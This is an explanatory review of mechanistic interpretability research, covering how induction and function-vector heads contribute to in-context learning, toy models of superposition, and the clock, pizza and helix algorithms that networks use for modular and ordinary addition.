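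In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, few heads ranked in the top 2 per cent both as induction heads and as function-vector heads. But the two scores were correlated, so removing the strongest induction heads could also remove some function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablations while sparing the top function-vector heads, using prompts with ten examples of a task followed by a question. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy little more than removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy considerably, even with the top induction heads left in place.

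On the measure Olsson and colleagues used, the result was reversed in most of the larger models, where removing induction heads did more harm, although the gap narrowed as model size increased. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different things. But in the 70-million-parameter model, both types of head mattered about equally for learning from examples, so extrapolating from that model would have led to wrong conclusions about the larger ones.

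Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads of seven Pythia models through training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, but no induction head had earlier behaved like a function-vector head. They suggested that learning induction might help models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism.

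Testing whether it is necessary requires changing the training. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model without rewarding it for predictions that an induction head could have made. Whenever a pair of tokens repeated an earlier pair, they excluded the second token from the loss. After 5,000 steps, this model continued repeated random sequences correctly 13.3 per cent of the time, compared with 93.7 per cent for an ordinary model. Excluding the same number of tokens at random gave 93.5 per cent, so the drop was not caused by training on fewer tokens.

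At some point in training, 12 of the ordinary model's 128 heads scored above 80 per cent on prefix matching, but only one of the altered model's heads did. The altered model also never went through the abrupt change. Yet by the end of training its accuracy was 19.5 per cent, against 20.6 for the ordinary model, on 34 tasks that require producing an answer rather than copying it, such as naming a country's capital. When Şahin and colleagues kept the answer out of the examples, the altered model did better, with 22.1 per cent against 15.1. It also still developed function-vector heads. The accuracies are low and some prefix matching survived, so induction may still help. But a model evidently does not need many induction heads to form suddenly in order to learn tasks of this kind from examples.

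The most recent ablations, on models built to a 3-billion-parameter design, support Yin and Steinhardt's finding that function-vector heads and induction heads contribute to different aspects of in-context learning. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary 36-layer model, one grown to that depth by repeatedly duplicating its layers during training, and one that applies some of its layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads impaired learning from examples more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads did more to reduce the improvement in prediction between early and late tokens.

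How a model acquired its depth also affected how much it relied on induction heads. Among models of equal depth, the duplicated and looped ones relied on them more than the ordinary one did, for both kinds of in-context learning. In the duplicated model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads that had formed when it had four layers.

Induction heads remain essential for some tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed all induction heads from models predicting artificial token sequences. Accuracy fell to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and dropped severely in the 3-billion model, whereas removing the same number of other heads had little effect. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports a substantial drop in in-context learning after removing the strongest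 prefix-matching heads from SpiritLM, a model of speech and text. Because these heads also tend to have high function-vector scores, this result is harder to attribute to induction alone.

### The missing MLP layers

Even for copying, attention heads are only part of the explanation. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the strongest induction head from small open models and, in a separate test, the whole MLP layer alongside it. Removing the MLP layer harmed copying at least as much as removing the head. In Pythia-70M, the in-context learning score fell by 2.16 without the MLP layer and by 1.41 without the head. The comparison is uneven because an MLP layer is much bigger than a single head.

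Elhage and colleagues considered difficulty with MLP layers the main weakness of their method. These layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many attention heads interact with them, so the method could explain less than a third of such a model. In a one-layer transformer with an MLP layer, path expansion can still show which tokens activate a neuron and which logits the neuron raises. It cannot divide the neuron into simpler parts, so it helps only if someone can work out what the whole neuron means. Elhage and colleagues had little success interpreting neurons, except for some about 5 per cent of the way through a model, which often responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings. They suspected that superposition made the other neurons hard to interpret.

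## The toy model of superposition

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues investigated this suspicion using a network whose features they had chosen. They wanted to know whether a network can pass features through a layer with fewer dimensions than features and still recover them, and under what conditions training produces such a network.

### Features through a narrow layer

The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network multiplies x by a matrix W to get a shorter list h of m numbers, then tries to rebuild the original list:

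h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i. Wᵀ contains the same directions, so the network reads each feature along the direction it used to write it. Before the ReLU, the reading for feature i is

|Wᵢ|² xᵢ + Σ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ

where the sum runs over all the other features j. The first term is the feature itself, the sum is interference, and bᵢ is a constant that the network learns. Training minimizes the average of

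Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Importance stands in for the fact that some features do more than others to improve a real model's predictions.

Without the ReLU, the network gives each of the m most important features its own dimension and ignores the rest, however sparse the features are. The ReLU changes this because it sets negative readings to zero, which is the correct output for an absent feature. If only feature j is active and feature i points partly in the opposite direction, the reading for i is negative and the ReLU corrects it. A negative bᵢ can also remove small positive readings, though it lowers the reading when feature i is present. Most of the remaining error comes from inputs with two or more active features, which quickly become rare as features become sparser.

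### Two features in one dimension

In the smallest case, two equally important, independent features share a single hidden dimension. Each feature is active with probability p and, when active, has a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With weights of +1 and −1 and no bias, the hidden value is h = x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

If only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right. If x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.3, the outputs are 0.4 and 0, each too low by 0.3. Whenever both features are active, each output is too low by the smaller of the two values, s. The smaller of two uniform numbers has density 2(1 − s), so the average of its square is

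∫₀¹ 2s²(1 − s) ds = 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6

There are two such errors, and both features are active with probability p². The expected loss from sharing the dimension is therefore

p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3

The alternative is to store the first feature perfectly and always output the mean of the second, which is p/2. The loss is then the variance of the second feature. Its square averages p/3, so the variance is

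p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4

Sharing wins when p²/3 is less than p/3 − p²/4, which simplifies to p < 4/7.

| Probability that a feature is active | Loss if they share the dimension | Loss if one feature has it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00003 | 0.0033 |
| 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.0308 |
| 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.1042 |
| 1 | 0.3333 | 0.0833 |

Sharing cuts the loss by a factor of about nine at p = 0.1, but quadruples it when both features are always active.

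The gain from superposition depends entirely on the ReLU. Shi and colleagues show that, for features that are either on or off, the best linear estimate of each feature from x₁ − x₂ leaves half of its variance unexplained. The same is true here. Each feature has variance p/3 − p²/4, so the two unexplained halves add up to exactly the loss from dropping one feature.

Importance moves the threshold. If the second feature has importance I, below the first feature's importance of 1, the same algebra gives

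p < 4I / (2 + 5I)

With I = 0.1, sharing is beneficial only when the features are active less than 16 per cent of the time. Training can also adjust the weights and biases, so the threshold in a trained network may differ from the one in the formula.

### Phase changes and regular shapes

Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size across a range of sparsities and importances, ten for each combination. The networks either did not represent the second feature, used the whole dimension for it, or stored it opposite the first, and the boundaries between these outcomes were mostly sharp. Judging by the formulas, the boundaries are sharp because the best weights jump from (1, 0) to (1, −1) once features are sparse enough for the second arrangement to have the lower loss. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with abrupt transitions in physics.

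In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly for a network without biases. He found that the best weights shift smoothly in some places. He also found a solution, when features are common and both are important, in which both weights are about 0.71 and the network outputs the average of the two features in place of each one.

The network had two dimensions to represent five features of unequal importance, and it stored more of them when they were active less often. When the features were always active, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon.

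The pentagon shows how much interference the network can tolerate. If one feature in a regular pentagon has strength 1 and the rest are absent, the readings are 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbors and −0.81 for the two far corners. The ReLU removes the negative readings. A small negative bias reduces the positive ones, and slightly longer direction vectors compensate for this.

Elhage and colleagues then trained a larger network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They measured what share of a dimension each feature received:

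Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including i. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and each of two opposite features scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The scores clustered at a few fractions that correspond to regular shapes, although they could have fallen anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature |
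|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Several of these shapes are also solutions to the Thomson problem, the problem of how electrons arrange themselves on a sphere as they repel one another. The 30-dimensional space contained many small shapes at right angles to each other, so features in different shapes did not interfere.

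Language models probably don't contain such tidy shapes. Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry was probably in part a quirk of their toy model, and it was fragile even there. When they made one feature of a pentagon about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement dropped that feature and placed the other four in two opposite pairs. Redwood Research replicated the main results but found quite different phase diagrams with other activation functions. Shi and colleagues describe a related model, with a simpler loss, that tends to form one large block of overlapping features instead of many small shapes. The general trade-off between dropping features and tolerating interference seems much more likely to carry over to language models.

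### The absolute-value experiment

Like the residual stream, the hidden layer in these experiments has no privileged basis, because no ReLU acts on its individual entries. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues needed a network that had to use a nonlinear hidden layer. They let the features range from −1 to 1 and trained the network to output their absolute values:

h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

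Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), two neurons can compute the absolute value of one feature exactly. A network with three features and six neurons learned to do this. A larger network had 100 features of declining importance but only 40 neurons, enough for 20 features if no two features shared a neuron.

These networks differed only in how often their features were active. When features were active at least 30 per cent of the time, every neuron represented a single feature. At 10 per cent, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic. At 1 per cent, some neurons were monosemantic and others highly polysemantic, and the most important features tended to have their own neurons. At 0.1 per cent, every neuron was highly polysemantic.

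Many of the neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. They would look monosemantic if judged only by their strongest activations, and researchers have seen the same pattern in language models.

Elhage and colleagues also worked out how some neurons served two features. In their simplified example, a neuron has input weights of 2 for feature A and −½ for feature B, and output weights of ½ for A and 2 for B. If A is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, which correctly adds 1 to A's output but also adds 4 to B's. If B is −1, the activation is ½, which correctly adds 1 to B's output and only ¼ to A's. A therefore interferes with B much more than B does with A. A second neuron strongly lowers B's output whenever A would have raised it, and the final ReLU turns the negative result into zero.

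Understanding this circuit requires studying both neurons together, because the first neuron alone appears to make a serious error that the whole network does not make.

### Why storing features is cheaper than computing them

The absolute-value network shows that neurons can compute in superposition, but not how many features they can handle. A network can store far more features than it can newly compute.

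The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. To store K features of which only a few are active at once, a layer therefore needs a number of dimensions proportional to log K. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, gives a formula for how many are enough when the directions are random. If k features are active and there is no other noise, every reading will be within ε of the truth, except with probability δ, as long as the number of dimensions is at least about

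(2k / ε²) × ln(2K / δ)

With two active features, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 306 dimensions for a million features and only 527 for a trillion. An error below 0.5 is enough to tell a feature of strength 1 from an absent one. With 20 features active at once, a million features need about 3,060 dimensions. The guarantee covers a typical case with random directions. If a single linear readout has to work for every possible combination of k active features, the number of dimensions needed grows roughly with k² instead.

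Computing is different because the weights have to specify what to compute. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, studied layers that combine pairs of features with a logical AND, such as "the text is in French and mentions a dog". Suppose a network must be able to produce any ordered list of K such ANDs, depending on how someone sets its weights. There are so many possible lists that it takes about K log K bits to specify one. A layer that connects n neurons to n others has n² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, n² must be at least proportional to K log K, so

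n ≥ constant × √(K log K)

If the constant is 1 and the logarithm has base 2, a million ANDs take about 4,500 neurons and a trillion take about 6.3 million. A network with n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features of this kind. Adler and Shavit built a network that comes close to this limit. Adler and colleagues later found that small networks trained on such tasks use one of the techniques in the construction.

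Hänni and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, appear to do better than the limit allows. They proved that one layer can make the AND of every pair of d features readable, about d²/2 pairs in all, with a number of neurons that grows roughly as √d. Each neuron takes input from a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it stays at zero unless at least two of its features are active. The average of the neurons connected to both feature A and feature B shows whether both are active. A third active feature will set off a few of those neurons by mistake, but if features are sparse, the average stays close to the right answer.

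The two results are compatible because Adler and Shavit's limit applies to a network design that must be able to carry out any task in a large family, while "all pairs" is one fixed task that takes very few bits to specify. It is less clear how either result applies to networks of realistic size. In one version of the construction by Hänni and colleagues, the number of neurons grows with the eighth power of log d. For a million features, that factor alone is about 25 billion.

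Hänni and colleagues also found that suitable random layers make all these ANDs readable. Therefore, being able to read "French and mentions a dog" from a language model's neurons does not show that the model uses it.

### The compressed computation dispute

The theoretical constructions do not show that training finds such solutions. In 2025 Braun and colleagues appeared to have a clear example of a trained network that had found one. The network had 50 hidden neurons and had to output ReLU(xᵢ) for each of 100 sparse features. One neuron can do this for one feature, so the obvious solution is to handle 50 features perfectly and ignore the rest. The trained network achieved a lower loss than this solution, apparently by computing more functions than it had neurons.

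Researchers call this compressed computation, which may or may not be computation in superposition. *Compressed Computation* (2025) points out that the two are hard to tell apart in toy models like the absolute-value network, because their hidden layer is smaller than their input.

Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in the example, according to Shi and colleagues' review. The network of Braun and colleagues also had a fixed random embedding and a connection that bypassed the neurons. Together, these changed the task to

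y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M mixes the features linearly. When Bhagat and colleagues removed M, the advantage over the obvious solution disappeared, even if they started from a network that had already been trained with it. The directions used by the neurons also lay mostly among the 50 strongest directions of M. The network seems to have lowered its loss by fitting the accidental mixing rather than by computing extra ReLUs. The loss curves come from single training runs, however, and Bhagat and colleagues could not fully explain the trained network.

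Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained on the task without the mixing. With squared error, the network again handled half the features and dropped the others. With the fourth power of the error, it spread its errors almost evenly over all 100. This makes sense because a higher power penalizes a few large errors much more than many small ones. Ten errors of 0.1 add a tenth as much to the loss as one error of 1 under squared error, but a thousandth as much under the fourth power.

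In the network trained on the fourth-power loss, each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When the experimenters moved one feature's pattern of activity onto the neurons of another, the network's strongest output switched to that other feature in every pair they tested. This is good evidence of computation in superposition, though the outputs were on average only about 81 per cent as steep as they should have been. The original network probably did not compute in superposition, but a different training objective can produce one that does. Language models train on neither loss, so the experiments do not show which solution language models would find.

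### When interference helps

In most of these toy models, features occur independently, but in real text they do not. Elhage and colleagues experimented with small groups of correlated features and found that networks tended to store them at right angles, or side by side if there was no room. With even less room, the networks merged two correlated features into one direction. They placed features that never occurred together in opposite directions, where their interference does no harm.

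*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) used correlations from real text. The features were the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding words like "the". Each input recorded which of these words appeared in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The network was the same as in the original toy model, so the researchers still knew every feature and its direction.

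Interference can make the network's readings of which words are in a text more accurate. "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, and the network gave them overlapping directions. When both words are in the text, "December" correctly raises the reading for "Christmas". If a text lists all twelve months, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel out. The ReLU and a negative bias remove most of the false readings that remain.

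The network relied heavily on context to reconstruct words related to the Beatles. It could barely reconstruct "Beatles" when the word appeared alone, but in real contexts it recovered more than half of the variance in that word and in the band members' surnames. Context improved the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the test samples that contained "Beatles".

This kind of storage also requires smaller weights. If the network relies on the ReLU to filter out interference, each feature needs a direction of length about 1, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of features. If it relies on correlations instead, the sum can be as low as the number of dimensions. Weight decay, which gradually shrinks the weights, therefore favors relying on correlations. With 800 dimensions, the clusters of related words were weak without weight decay and reappeared with it.

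The months of the year formed a circle, in calendar order, because neighboring months tend to appear in the same texts. Other researchers had already found such circles and clusters in language models, and neither resembles the pentagons and tetrahedra of the original toy model. Prieto and colleagues found that a linear readout explained 98 per cent of the months' variance, even though no two months were at right angles. But most words still needed the ReLU. In one network with 800 dimensions, 522 of the most frequent words passed the test for a linear readout, and 4,073 could be recovered only with a nonlinear one.

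Interference that usually helps can mislead when the context is unusual. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas in July", where a network cannot rely on "December" to raise the reading for "Christmas". More generally, a high reading may partly reflect what usually appears in similar texts rather than what is in the current one. Methods for recovering features from activations, which later became a major part of the field, must also deal with this problem.

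### Are language models in this regime?

Elhage and colleagues supported the toy model by showing that it matched what researchers had already seen in real networks. Real layers often contain both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. In InceptionV1, neurons become more polysemantic in later layers, where features are more specific and presumably sparser. These matches are reasonable, but a rotation of the features could also explain polysemantic neurons. Some researchers who re-examined neurons in 2026 argue that superposition was the wrong explanation.

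The argument for superposition is stronger at the output layer. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, note that Llama 3 8B has a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens. The model needs an output direction for every token, so many of these directions must overlap. But this count doesn't show how many features the model holds in its middle layers.

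Stevinson and colleagues also tested the prediction that small, deliberate changes to an input can cause errors by exploiting the overlaps that superposition creates. Elhage and colleagues had found that their toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to such attacks as superposition formed. In similar small networks, Stevinson and colleagues calculated the best attack from the feature directions alone. Attacks found by a standard search pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. Stevinson and colleagues also found the predicted structure in image classifiers, mostly ones to which they had added a narrow layer. This shows that interference can cause errors in networks with many layers, but it is not evidence about how language models store features.

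The toy model can be compared most directly with language models on how loss changes with size. Larger language models have lower loss, and the improvement follows a regular curve. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used a version of the toy model with up to 10,240 features to study how loss should fall as the number of dimensions m grows. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing the weight decay.

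With little superposition, the network drops its rarest features, and the loss is roughly the total frequency of the dropped features. How fast the loss falls with the number of dimensions, m, then depends on the feature frequencies. If the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/i^1.2, the loss falls as 1/m^0.2, so doubling m reduces it by only 13 per cent. With strong superposition, the network stores every feature, and the loss comes from overlaps between them. The squared overlap between two random vectors of length 1 averages 1/m, because the squares of each vector's m coordinates add up to 1. The loss should therefore fall as 1/m, and it did for a wide range of feature frequencies, though not when the frequencies fell off very steeply.

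Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models. They treated each token as a feature and found strong superposition in the output layer. Shi and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, which means that doubling a model's width would cut the width-dependent part of its loss by about 47 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in the toy model. That is close for such a simple model. However, a curve of this shape could have other causes, and tokens in the output layer are only a small part of what a language model represents.

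In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a related toy model to study how superposition affects training time. Without superposition, the network learned common features first and rare ones much later, at a rate that depended on the data. When they forced the features into fewer dimensions, the network learned them in parallel, and for much of training the loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/time whatever the data. In one case, the exponent on time rose from 0.09 to about 1. But having fewer dimensions also limited how low the loss could go, and the experiment used fixed random directions, unlike a language model.

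Shi and colleagues suggest testing the scaling result more strictly by checking whether interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers vary a model's width or the frequencies of its features. A match would be harder to explain by coincidence than a single exponent close to 1.

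## The modular addition network

Elhage and colleagues had little success interpreting MLP layers, even in one-layer transformers. Nanda, Chan and colleagues got much further in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), which studied a one-layer transformer trained on a task with a simple mathematical structure.

The network's task is to add two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The input is the two numbers followed by an equals sign, and the network gives its answer at the position of the equals sign. Each number has its own token, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes between 4 and 6. The network has four attention heads, 512 neurons and a residual stream of 128 dimensions. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it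 on the rest.

### Addition as rotation

Numbers modulo 113 wrap around like the hours on a clock, so one can add them by adding angles. The network places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k is the frequency, or how many times the angle goes around the circle as a increases from 0 to 113.

First, the embedding matrix converts a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The attention and MLP layers then combine these into the cosine and sine of the sum:

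cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the output weights give every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This last step is easy for a network because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each c and can be used as weights. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

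Addition modulo 7 with k = 1 is small enough to do by hand. Neighboring numbers are 51.4 degrees apart, which puts 5 at the point (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 at (−0.90, −0.43). For 5 + 4, the formulas give

cosine: (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22

sine: (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97

The point (−0.22, 0.97) is the position of 2, which is correct because 9 − 7 = 2. The scores are:

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
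|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With 113 numbers on the circle, the nearest wrong answers score 0.998 at any single frequency, which is too close to the right answer's score of 1 to distinguish them reliably. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). For example, an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, but if all five frequencies count equally, it totals only 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

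### How well the formula fits

Nanda and colleagues found the frequencies with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. The embedding matrix contained only six sizeable waves, and the rest of the network used five of them.

If the formula is right, the neurons should affect the logits along only ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Ten such directions reproduced the weights from neurons to logits almost exactly. The predicted sine or cosine of a + b explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the MLP activations along each direction. The formula, with one adjustable coefficient per frequency, accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in all 1.4 million logits.

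Ablations supported this account. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the loss, whereas removing any other frequency did not increase it. Keeping only the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70 per cent. Removing the ten directions from the MLP activations raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

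Most of the individual neurons were also interpretable. For 433 of the 512, a simple formula with a single frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variance in activation. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formula raised the loss by only 3 per cent and left accuracy unchanged. The sums that activate one of these neurons most are scattered across the whole addition table, so someone who looked only at those sums, without checking for a periodic pattern, would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

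### Gradual learning behind a sudden jump

The network learned its training examples quickly but did badly on the test sums until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times. Its test accuracy then rose to nearly 100 per cent. This delayed jump is called grokking. Nanda and colleagues used their formula to show that the network had been developing the general method for a long time before the jump, although the jump makes the discovery look sudden.

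Two measures show how the network's method changes during training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the logits, so it falls as the general method improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those five frequencies are removed. It stays low if the network has memorized the examples and rises as the network comes to depend on the general method.

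The network memorized the training examples in the first 1,400 passes through the data. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, although ordinary training and test loss barely changed. The general method was therefore taking over before test accuracy improved. The network lost its memorized answers, and test loss dropped, only between passes 9,400 and 14,000. Weight decay probably drove both changes, because the general method needs smaller weights than memorization. Without weight decay or similar regularization, the networks did not grok.

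Computing the two measures requires knowing which frequencies the finished network uses. Nanda and colleagues could use them to explain a jump after the fact, but had no way to predict when one would happen.

### Clock and pizza

Nanda and colleagues found broadly the same algorithm with other prime moduli and numbers of layers. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that a small change to the architecture can produce a different algorithm. They trained networks to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others in which each head always gave every position the same weight. Both kinds placed the numbers on circles and learned the task perfectly.

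Zhong and colleagues call the algorithm described above the clock. The clock has to multiply values that depend on a by values that depend on b. Attention can do this because a head multiplies the information it moves by attention weights that also depend on the input. Networks with fixed attention can't, and they used an algorithm the paper calls the pizza.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle. Their midpoint is

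cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

so it lies on a line at half the angle of the sum, and the network has to double that angle. In the example of 5 + 4 modulo 7, the two points are at 257 and 206 degrees and their midpoint is at 231. Doubling this gives 463 degrees, or 103 after a full turn, which is again the position of 2. To double an angle t, the network can use the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. This needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute.

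The pizza algorithm has a weakness that the clock lacks. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the center, although 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10. The scores show the same problem:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks to zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues used this to tell the algorithms apart. When they left only one circle in a network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in its outputs, and the clock formula about 75 per cent. The network compensated for the shrinking factor by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. It got 33 per cent of the sums right with one circle and 91 per cent with three.

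Zhong and colleagues also mixed fixed and ordinary attention in different proportions. The networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as the share of ordinary attention increased, and wider networks needed a larger share before switching. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34 per cent of one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6 to 12 per cent of networks with two to four layers did. The test for a circle was strict and most of the networks had weakened attention, so these figures do not refute Nanda and colleagues' findings. But they show that fully understanding one trained network is not enough to know what a slightly different one has learned, even on the same task.

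Researchers still disagree about how different the clock and the pizza are. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) says only that the two architectures are "claimed to learn" the clock and the pizza. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) credits work from 2025 with unifying all the known algorithms as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem. That theorem identifies a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. Similarly, each frequency in this network narrows down the possible answers until only one is left.

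*The Discrete-Log Clock* extends the analysis to modular multiplication, where earlier researchers had found that networks used all frequencies in no clear pattern. Multiplication becomes addition of exponents if each number is written as a power of the same base. Modulo 7, for example, 4 is 3⁴ and 5 is 3⁵, so their product is 3⁹, which equals 3³, or 6. A network can therefore look disordered only because researchers have listed the numbers in the wrong order.

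### Number waves in language models

Language models mostly do ordinary addition, in which the answer does not wrap around, but its last digit does, so a model could use circles for part of the calculation. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found evidence of this in GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model that they trained further on sums of numbers up to 260. They converted the output of each attention and MLP layer into logits. For 15 + 93, some layers favored all numbers near 108, while others favored all even numbers or all numbers ending in 8. The strongest short waves in the logits had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

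Zhou and colleagues then filtered out either the long waves, which give the approximate size of the answer, or the short ones, which give remainders. Without filtering, the model got 99.7 per cent of the sums right.

| Waves removed | From attention layers | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

As expected, removing the long waves from the MLP layers often made answers wrong by 10, 50 or 100, while removing the short waves from the attention layers made them wrong by less than 6.

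These waves came from training on text. The same architecture trained only on addition had none and reached 94.4 per cent accuracy. A smaller version, GPT-2 small, reached only 54 per cent on its own, but 100 per cent when Zhou and colleagues gave it number embeddings from a model trained on text. The waves' periods also reflect decimal notation, whereas addition modulo 113 does not favor a frequency of 14 over any other.

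Waves alone are weak evidence that a model represents remainders. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. They also tested how well a simple classifier could read a number's last digit from its embedding, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. It scored 85 on a transformer but about 0 on an LSTM trained on the same text, although the LSTM had the stronger wave. A peak shows that the average embedding differs between last digits, but the groups still overlap if embeddings of numbers with the same last digit vary much more than those averages do.

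Fu and colleagues include Nanda and colleagues among those who inferred modular structure from such peaks. The criticism applies less to Nanda and colleagues, because the ablations showed that the small network depended on its waves. The filtering experiment provides similar evidence for GPT-2-XL.

### A helix or a bag of heuristics

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the clock algorithm in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, without training the models further. They described each number from 0 to 99 by nine values: the number itself, and a sine and cosine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this a generalized helix because a line combined with a circle makes a helix.

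To test whether GPT-J uses a helix to represent numbers in addition, researchers changed the first number in a sum, then replaced the model's activations at that number with the helix for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21. Inserting the actual activations raised it by 8.34, and a standard nine-dimensional summary of them raised it by 6.13. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, brought the helices for the two numbers, a and b, to the final position. MLP layers 14 to 18 produced a helix for a + b, and later layers turned it into an answer.

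Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one. They note that Nanda and colleagues had not isolated it in the small network either. The pizza algorithm also ends with the sine and cosine of a + b, so finding a helix for the sum does not show which of the two algorithms a model uses. The evidence was also weaker in Llama than in the other two models.

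Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already proposed that language models use no single algorithm for arithmetic. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, and found that about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough for most of the arithmetic in Llama 3 8B. Each neuron seemed to follow a simple rule. One fired for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and so slightly raised the logit of 158 for "226 − 68". Others fired when a number was even or within a certain range. The right answer gets the highest logit because many of these neurons raise it, a mechanism Nikankin and colleagues call a "bag of heuristics".

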